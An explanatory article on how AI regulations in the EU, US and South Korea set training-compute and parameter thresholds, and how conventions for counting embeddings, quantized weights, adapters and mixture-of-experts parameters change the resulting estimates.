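# How AI Regulation Measures Parameters, Training Compute and Model Identity

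## The quantities that AI laws count, and the thresholds they set

Several laws on artificial intelligence apply only to models above a certain size, so that they cover a small number of very large models without burdening everyone who builds a small one. Most of these laws measure size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). A company whose model exceeds it normally has to assess the model for large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California and South Korea set the threshold at 10^26. Some legal texts also count parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

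These figures depend on what people decide to count. A developer who leaves out an early stage of training, or treats a revised model as a new one, will get a different total for the same software, and the difference can move the model across a legal threshold.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program converts text into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies by the parameters and adds up the results, through many layers, to predict what comes next. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless.

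Training makes a model's parameters useful. The developer's computers feed the model text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats this over a whole collection of text, which for a large model contains trillions of tokens.

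Most developers begin with pre-training, one long run on a broad mixture of data. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples, say to make it answer questions instead of continuing a text. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes this later training as far less demanding than pre-training. It also notes that the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run.

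Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. One multiplication or addition of two such numbers is one FLOP. The EU's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half of the European threshold. Doubling the data raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

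FLOP per second is a different quantity from FLOP, but people often confuse them because "FLOPS" is used for both. FLOP measures an amount of work, like the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second measures speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. One H100 running at that speed would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations, while 10,000 of them, each achieving 40% of peak speed, would need about 29 days. The total is the same in both cases, which is why lawmakers use FLOP to describe a model and FLOP per second to describe hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of each kind, 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

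### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Ideally, a regulator would assess how dangerous a model is, but nobody can do that before the model exists. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the AI Act, acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release.

Training compute can be estimated much earlier. Developers have to plan a large run and allocate chips to it in advance, so they know roughly how many operations it will involve before it starts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold can account for both. The Commission also considers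 training compute "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate".

Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error on unseen text to the compute, data and parameters used to train it. The error falls smoothly as these inputs grow together. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The paper replies that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, compute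 predicts a model's general ability much better than it predicts any particular dangerous skill.

Training near the frontier costs many millions of dollars and takes specialised hardware, so a high compute threshold spares universities, small firms and hobbyists without a list of exemptions. A regulator can also check the compute figure afterwards, at least in principle. The Commission's Joint Research Centre addressed this in a 2025 study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (the JRC compute report), part of its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study covers how to estimate training compute and how to verify what developers declare.

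### The European Union's two thresholds

The AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market. Its basic category is the general-purpose AI model, which "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models in a smaller category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have heavier duties that cover evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

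The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no number, but Recital 98 does. Under that recital, models with "at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human-added labels), should count as significantly general. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding by themselves. In guidelines published on 18 July 2025, the European Commission converted this figure into compute, reasoning that training a billion-parameter model on plenty of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. Its indicative criterion is that the model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and that the model can generate language, as text or speech, or images or video from text.

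The criterion is only indicative. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained to transcribe speech using 10^24 FLOP. It generates text and used ten times the threshold compute, so it meets the criterion, but it isn't a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe speech. A chess model trained with the same compute doesn't meet the criterion, because it generates none of the listed outputs. An unusually general model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, however, still falls under the Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

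The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under paragraph 2, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

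Under Recital 111, "cumulative" compute includes the compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (the production of training text by other models) and fine-tuning. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, so two figures for the same model can differ and both be correct.

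Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of the provider knowing that it will. In practice this moves the duty to the planning stage, because the Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the first estimate is below the threshold, providers are expected to keep monitoring the total. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures (the guidelines give 2.3 × 10^25 as an example) and describe how the provider arrived at it.

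A provider can rebut the presumption, though not easily, by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite its compute. The most natural argument is that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission asks for benchmark results or forecasts to support it. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the further the model's compute is above 10^25, the more that counts against the provider. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have already dealt with the risk, because in its view such a model still poses risks that need ongoing management. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and they end only when the Commission tells the provider it agrees that the model presents no systemic risk.

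The European Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, so a model that would have ranked among the leaders in 2024 may have a plausible case for exclusion a few years later, even though its recorded compute has not changed.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the upper category. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, the model's kinds of input and output, its benchmark results and its reach. The annex sets no figure for parameters, which are one factor for the Commission to weigh. The Commission may also estimate compute from the cost, duration or energy consumption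 of the training. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The legislators expected the 10^25 threshold to become outdated. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original number, and whether to raise it is disputed.

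Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, although the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give models already on the market before that date until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to its own account, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, intends to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers where those discussions are not enough.

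### Thresholds in the United States and South Korea

Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold of this kind, in the United States. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the class of models it addressed, also required "at least tens of billions of parameters". President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

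California and New York have both used the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislature first passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. New York's RAISE Act initially combined the same threshold with a minimum computing cost of $100 million, but amendments have since brought it close to California's law. South Korea sets its threshold in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

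| Legal text | Operations in training | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 floating-point operations, cumulative | None, but the provider can rebut the presumption | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | In use; not binding |
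| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for biological sequence data | At least tens of billions of parameters | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
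| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | Further criteria on technology and risk | In force since 22 January 2026 |

Europe's threshold is a tenth of the others, so a developer that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the European Commission, but the same model is well below the thresholds in California and South Korea. The executive order and SB 53 count both floating-point operations and integer operations, in which the numbers have no exponent, while the European text names only floating-point operations. This has made little difference for most training so far, but it is unclear whether the European threshold covers work that developers move to integer arithmetic.

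The revenue tests reflect a separate judgement that a rich company can bear more paperwork than a poor one, and they give a regulator no information about the model.

### How well compute stands in for risk

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker considers them shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk that the evidence doesn't support. Small models keep overtaking much larger ones. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which performed worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B a year later. At six operations per parameter per training token, Llama's 15 trillion tokens come to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon's 3.5 trillion tokens.

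Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace holds for two years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP needs only about 1.6 × 10^24. Over roughly the period the research covered, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five per year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing more and more models with the abilities it was meant to catch.

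A newer problem is that training thresholds leave out computation used after training. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by sampling many answers and picking the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough computation at the point of use, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) also objects on legal principle that a FLOP threshold ties the law to one technique, when regulation should ideally be technologically neutral. It adds that the threshold may soon be a poor proxy for risk as distillation (training one model to imitate another) and specialised small models improve.

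Training compute is an indirect measure of the harm legislators care about. It only approximates a model's capability, and even a perfect measure of capability would not fully predict harm, which also depends on who uses the model and for what.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes using compute as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and the European rules mostly fit that description. The critics would be right if crossing 10^25 operations settled the matter, but their objection is less damaging to a first filter. A provider whose model is wrongly classified can contest the classification, though it must submit a notification and comply for a period. Missing a risky model is harder to correct. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents designation as the answer for risky models below the threshold, but the compute rule doesn't require their providers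 to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to notice the model first. California's law has no equivalent power to designate a single model, so a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold and isn't a frontier model under that law.

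## How a model's parameters are counted

The usual estimate of training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so an error in the count causes the same percentage error in the estimate. The AI Act also refers to the count directly, in the billion-parameter figure in Recital 98 and the designation criteria in Annex XIII. The Act does not define "parameter", and most models have several defensible counts. These usually lie within a few per cent of each other for a large model, but they can differ by a factor of two or more for a small model or a compressed file.

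### Embedding tables and shared weights

A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Training adjusts these numbers, so they are parameters by any ordinary definition. But a lookup takes almost no arithmetic, because the program only copies one row. The output layer, which has the same shape, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and this requires multiplying by the whole table. Many small models save memory by using one table for both jobs.

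Qwen3-0.6B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the same embedding table for input and output. The table holds 1,024 numbers for each of about 152,000 tokens, or about 156 million parameters. Qwen gives the model's size as 0.6 billion parameters, or 0.44 billion without embeddings. Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish their files, displays 0.8 billion for a copy titled *Qwen3-0.6B (CI source mirror)*. That copy probably contains the shared table twice, since 0.44 billion plus two tables of 0.156 billion comes to 0.75 billion, which rounds to 0.8 billion.

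Qwen trained the model on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training compute comes to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP without embeddings, 1.3 × 10^23 with the full parameter count, and 1.6 × 10^23 with the embedding table counted twice. The European Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models falls between the first two estimates. The full count gives the best estimate for this model because the output layer multiplies by the table for every token. For a model with separate input and output tables, the best estimate would include the output table but not the input table.

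Meta's Llama 3.2 1B also falls above or below the recital's figure depending on whether its embedding table is counted. The model has 1.24 billion parameters, including 263 million in the table, which it uses for both input and output. Without the table, it has 973 million.

Whether the count includes the embedding table matters less in larger models, because the table grows in proportion to the width of the layers, while the layers grow roughly with the square of their width. The input embedding table of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, accounts for 0.9 billion of its 671 billion parameters.

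### How the embedding count distorted a scaling law

The treatment of embeddings once contributed to a large error in how laboratories planned their training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, estimated how big a model a developer should train with a given amount of compute, and found that the best number of parameters grew with compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the estimate in 2022 and found an exponent of about 0.50. Their study is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test the result.

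Under Kaplan's law, the best use of 100 times the compute is to train a model 29 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, it is to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, in keeping with Kaplan's law. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

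Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out embeddings, while Hoffmann's included them. Kaplan's team also studied small models, in which embeddings make up a large share of the total. Two hypothetical models, each with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, show the effect. The first, with eight layers of width 512, has about 25 million parameters in its layers and another 26 million in its embedding table. The second, with 32 layers of width 4,096, has 6.4 billion in its layers and 0.2 billion in its table. The second model is 256 times as large as the first without embeddings, but only about 130 times as large with them. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study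 at small sizes and without embeddings, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law on two data sets and then removed the discrepancy by making three corrections. They included the output layer's computation, which Kaplan's team had left out, shortened the warm-up phase at the start of training, which was too long for small models, and tuned the optimiser settings to each model's size. Only the first correction concerns counting, so the counting convention was a substantial cause of the disagreement but probably not the only one. Leaving embeddings out was reasonable in itself, but the trend found in small models was then extended to much larger ones, which caused the problem.

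### "Effective" parameters

Google's Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops released in June 2025, comes in two sizes, E2B and E4B, where the E stands for "effective". According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, running E2B in the standard way loads more than 5 billion parameters, but a developer can reduce that to 1.91 billion.

Part of the saving comes from leaving out the parameters for images and sound when an application needs only text. The rest comes from per-layer embeddings, which are lookup tables that give each layer information about the current token. They involve little arithmetic, so a phone can keep them outside the fast memory of its AI chip. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) gives raw counts of 5 billion for E2B and 8 billion for E4B, with about 2 and 4 billion in the core layers that have to be in fast memory. Another Google DeepMind document,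 the *Gemma 3n model card*, gives a raw count of 6 billion for E2B, which is a fifth higher.

The effective count measures how much fast memory a phone needs to run the model. It omits some of the parameters that training adjusted, so using it as the parameter count could change a model's legal position. A model with E2B's proportions and half its size would have 0.96 billion effective parameters and about 2.5 billion in total, so only the total would exceed the recital's figure of one billion. If a developer trained a model of E2B's actual size on 8 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the usual formula would give 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP from the effective count and 2.4 × 10^23 from the total. The actual compute would lie between the two, probably nearer the lower figure for a model that mostly handles text, because the lookup tables add little computation.

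Gemma 3n also shares weights between models. The smaller model, E2B, is part of E4B, and Google trained them together, so adding their raw counts would count E2B's parameters twice. Sanseviero and Ballantyne explain that developers can also extract models of intermediate size by narrowing some layers of E4B from 16,384 units to as few as 8,192 and skipping others. One file from a single training run therefore contains a range of models with different parameter counts.

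Google has kept the convention for Gemma 4. Raschka's *per layer embeddings* lists Gemma 4 E2B at 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion with embeddings, and E4B at 4.5 billion effective and 8 billion with embeddings.

### Prediction modules and adapters

Developers sometimes publish a model with an optional component. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion process each token. The published files contain 685 billion, according to a note in DeepSeek's download instructions, because they also include a 14-billion-parameter multi-token prediction module.

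The module is an extra layer that predicts one token further ahead than the main model does. DeepSeek used this harder task during training to improve the model. After training, a user can delete the module or use it to speed up output through speculative decoding, in which the module drafts tokens and the main model checks them.

According to DeepSeek's documentation of the weight files, the 14 billion includes 11.5 billion parameters of the module's own, plus the embedding table and output layer it shares with the main model, at 0.9 billion each. The total is 682.5 billion if every parameter is counted once, and 684.3 billion if the shared parameters are counted again for the module. DeepSeek rounds the second figure up to 685 billion.

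The natural figure for someone who wants to run the model is 671 billion. A regulator interested in training has reason to include the module, since its parameters were trained with the rest and this took computation. Including it changes the total by only 2%, which would matter only for a model already very close to a threshold. The practice continues in newer models. NVIDIA (2026) lists 1.65 trillion parameters for its compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and mentions a speculative decoding module in the same set of files.

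Adapters raise a similar question for modified models. A developer can freeze a model's parameters and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), gives each adapted layer two narrow tables of numbers and adds their product to the layer's original parameters. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter for that layer has one table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, or about 131,000 parameters in total, 0.8% as many as the layer.

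The developer can then publish the result in three forms. The adapter file alone has 0.8% of the original parameter count for the layers it covers, but it is useless without the original model. The adapter and the original model together have 100.8% of that count. The developer can also permanently add the product to the original parameters, which gives a model with exactly as many parameters as the original that behaves as it did with the adapter attached. Only the adapter file could mislead anyone badly, because it can make a model with billions of parameters appear to have only a few million.

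### Packing several parameters into one number

Much bigger discrepancies arise from compressed files. Developers usually publish a model with 16 bits per parameter. Quantization reduces this, often to 4 bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. (Some developers also train at reduced precision, which affects the counting of operations rather than parameters.)

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The software therefore divides the parameters into groups, often of 64 or 128, and calculates a scale factor for each group so that the 16 values cover the group's range. It then replaces each parameter with the code, from 0 to 15, of the nearest value. Some methods also store a second number for each group, called a zero point, that shifts the range up or down.

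Computers handle memory in bytes of 8 bits, so most software has no convenient way to store a single 4-bit code. Instead, it packs several codes into one larger number. For instance, the codes 3 and 12 are 0011 and 1100 in binary, and joined together they make 00111100, which is 60. The file then stores one element, 60, for two of the model's parameters. A 32-bit integer can hold eight codes. A program that counts stored elements will therefore report half the true number of parameters if the file packs the codes into bytes, and an eighth if it packs them into 32-bit integers.

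Users regularly find that quantization changes a model's apparent parameter count. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models*, kdcyberdude asked why quantization had turned a 2,560 by 2,560 layer, with 6,553,600 parameters, into a list of 3,276,800 elements. The answer was that each byte held two parameters.

The other form of packing puzzled laiviet, in *Confusion about size on disk*, who loaded a 4-bit copy of Meta's first Llama model with 7 billion parameters and counted only 1,128,828,928. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 had become a block of 4,096 by 512 integers, an eighth of the original size, with two smaller blocks for the zero points and scale factors. From the published dimensions of the model it is possible to reconstruct the whole count, and it comes out exactly:

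| Part of the model | Parameters | Elements in the 4-bit file |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized layers | 6,476,005,376 | 809,500,672 |
| Zero points, packed eight to an integer | none | 6,324,224 |
| Scale factors, one per 128 parameters | none | 50,593,792 |
| Embedding table and output layer, not quantized | 262,144,000 | 262,144,000 |
| Normalisation layers, not quantized | 266,240 | 266,240 |
| Total | 6,738,415,616 | 1,128,828,928 |

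The element count is about a sixth of the true parameter count, rather than an eighth, because the scale factors and zero points add elements that are not parameters of the original model, and the unquantized tables keep their full size.

Packing can bring the count for a model just above a billion parameters below the one-billion threshold in Recital 98. Packing all of a 1.2-billion-parameter model would reduce the element count to 600 million with bytes or 150 million with 32-bit integers. Real packed copies of Llama 3.2 1B have higher counts, for the same reasons as in the table, but still below a billion. Hugging Face displays 764 million parameters for HF-Quantization's *meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B (Quantized)*, which puts two parameters in each byte. Of these elements, 486.5 million are in the layers, 262.7 million are in the embedding table, which was not packed, and about 15 million are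 scale factors.

The site shows 656 million parameters for another 4-bit copy, joshmiller656's *Llama3.2-1B-Instruct-AWQ-INT4*. This copy packs eight parameters into each 32-bit integer, which reduces the layers to about 122 million elements. The total matches only if the file also contains the embedding table twice, in which case the duplicate partly offsets the undercount from packing. The site shows the correct 1.24 billion for an 8-bit copy, also titled *meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B (Quantized)*, because an 8-bit parameter fills a byte and needs no packing.

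Compressing the model should not change how the law treats it, because a compressed copy still has 1.24 billion parameters, each stored less precisely, and the recital concerns a model's size and training rather than the layout of its files. However, someone who screens models by the parameter count shown on a web page would miss both 4-bit copies.

### How Hugging Face arrives at the number it displays

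The same error affects much larger models. NVIDIA distributes a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. NVIDIA describes the conversion as a reduction from 16 to 4 bits per parameter, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Performance also hardly changes, with the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 87.3 to 87.2. Yet the Hugging Face page for this version lists 230 billion parameters, even though the model's name includes "405B".

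The difference comes from how the parameters are packed. About 402 billion of them are in layers that NVIDIA quantized. Packed two per byte, they take up 201 billion elements. The 4-bit format also has a scale factor for every 16 parameters, which adds 25 billion elements. The embedding table and output layer, still at 16 bits, add another 4 billion. The site lists NVIDIA's 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, as having 397 billion.

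Hugging Face calculates a model's parameter count from a header at the beginning of the model's file. Most models on the site use the safetensors format, whose header lists the type and dimensions of every tensor (a block of numbers). Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that software can fetch this list with small requests, without downloading the model, and that the site uses it to display information about models. The software multiplies each tensor's dimensions together and adds up the results. A tensor of 4,096 by 512 counts as 2,097,152 parameters, whatever its elements contain.

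One user demonstrated this by uploading a model containing only zeros. The page for *vacuum-16t* displays 16.5 trillion parameters, enough to put it at the top of the site's list by size. Its headers list 3,841 tensors of 65,536 by 65,536, plus one other tensor. Because all the blocks of data were identical, the uploader had to transfer only about 692 kilobytes, though the files take up 8.25 terabytes of storage quota. A later upload, *leviathan-19t*, raised the record for an empty model to 19 trillion parameters.

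Hugging Face's software can correct for packing in some cases. *Interface*, a page of Hugging Face's developer documentation, lists settings that the software reads from a model's configuration, including the number of bits and the parts of the model that the publisher did not convert. The software can use these settings to calculate the number of parameters from the number of packed elements. This is probably why mlx-community's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, a converted version of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, displays the full 1 trillion parameters although its files contain 32-bit integers. The software evidently does not correct the count for every model, as the NVIDIA page still showed 230 billion in July 2026.

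An error in the displayed parameter count also makes any training compute estimate based on it wrong. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the true size. With 230 billion parameters, the estimate is 2.2 × 10^25, still above the European threshold for systemic risk. But if the parameters were packed eight to an integer, with one scale factor per 128 parameters, counting elements would give about 58 billion, and the estimate would fall to 5.4 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Calculating the parameter count from the layer dimensions in the model's configuration avoids the problem and takes a few minutes.

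### From one billion parameters to 10^23 operations

Recital 98 combines a billion parameters with "a large amount of data", and nobody can convert that into compute without knowing how much data is meant. The Commission based its compute figure on what developers did in practice, and the figure changed tenfold within three months.

The AI Office first proposed a training compute threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025. It based the threshold on four unnamed models. Training took 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP for two language models with about a billion parameters, 7.5 × 10^22 for a language model with 3.8 billion, and 1.2 × 10^23 for an image generator with a billion. The highest figure is 40 times the lowest.

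The final guidelines of July 2025 raised it to 10^23. The European Commission explained in a footnote that academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the earlier examples purely for research, and that such models were not representative of those the Act should cover. It dropped the two smallest figures, kept the other two models and added six more:

| Model | Parameters | Data or chip time | Estimated training compute |
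|---|---|---|---|
| A, language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| B, images | 1 billion | 200,000 hours on A100 chips | 10^23 FLOP |
| C, language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| D, language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| E, language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| F, language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
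| G, language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens, with repeats | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| H, language | 1 billion | 370,000 hours on H100 chips | 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

For six of the models, the Commission estimated training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For models B and H, it multiplied the chip time by half the chips' peak speed, assuming that training had run at that rate. The median of the eight estimates is about 1.5 × 10^23, so 10^23 is a round number towards the lower end of the sample.

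The largest model in the table, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below the 10^23 FLOP threshold, while the smallest, with 0.6 billion, exceeds it. Under the recital's size criterion alone, these results would be reversed. The smaller model exceeds the threshold because it was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 900 for the larger one. A model with exactly one billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP with nearly 17 trillion tokens. The Commission now in effect treats that as "a large amount of data", whereas the April draft implied 1.7 trillion tokens.

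The sample is a weak basis for such a precise threshold. Excluding research models makes sense if the aim is to spare universities, but the criterion is supposed to indicate generality, which does not depend on who trained the model. The estimates also depend on the conventions used to calculate them. Model C has the same size and training data as Qwen3-0.6B, and its compute estimate would fall to 9.5 × 10^22, below the threshold, if its embedding table were excluded. The guidelines define the parameter count in the formula as the total, but a footnote describes the result as "non-embedding compute" and cites the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which excluded embeddings.

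Model H has the highest estimate in the table, and its description fits Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Multiplying its parameters by its training tokens and then by six gives 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the threshold. Meta used the outputs of larger Llama models to train it, and running those models may account for some of the chip time.

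## Total and active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

A dense model processes every token with all the parameters in its layers. A mixture-of-experts model, now the standard design for large language models, uses only a small part of the model for each token. Its developer can therefore quote two parameter counts, the total and the number active for a single token. These can differ by a factor of 30 or more, so an estimate of training compute depends heavily on which count goes into the formula.

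### How a router picks experts

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 58 of that model's 61 layers each contain a router, 256 experts it can choose from, and one shared expert that processes every token. A token reaches each of these layers as a list of 7,168 numbers, and the router has a list of the same length for each of the 256 experts. The router multiplies the token's list by each expert's list position by position, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the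 token, and the other 248 are not used for it. The layer combines the eight outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and adds the shared expert's output. The next layer repeats the selection with its own router and experts.

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an uncorrected router usually settles on a small subset of experts, and the others then learn very little. To counter this, DeepSeek added an adjustment to each expert's score when ranking the experts. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. With perfect balance, each of the 256 experts processes one token in 32.

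Both parameter counts follow from this layout. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The 257 experts in each of 58 layers hold about 656 billion parameters, 98% of the model's 671 billion. Each token uses nine experts in each of these layers, or about 23 billion parameters in total. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the active parameters to 37 billion.

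The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token and so all of them have to be loaded. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, although it does only as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 37 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, needs less computation per token than a dense model with 14 billion, but more memory. The total also limits how much the model can store from training, since experts retain what they have learned even when they are inactive.

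### DeepSeek-V3 and its successors under both counts

The usual formula for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, assumes that the model uses every parameter on every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold for systemic risk. Counting all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

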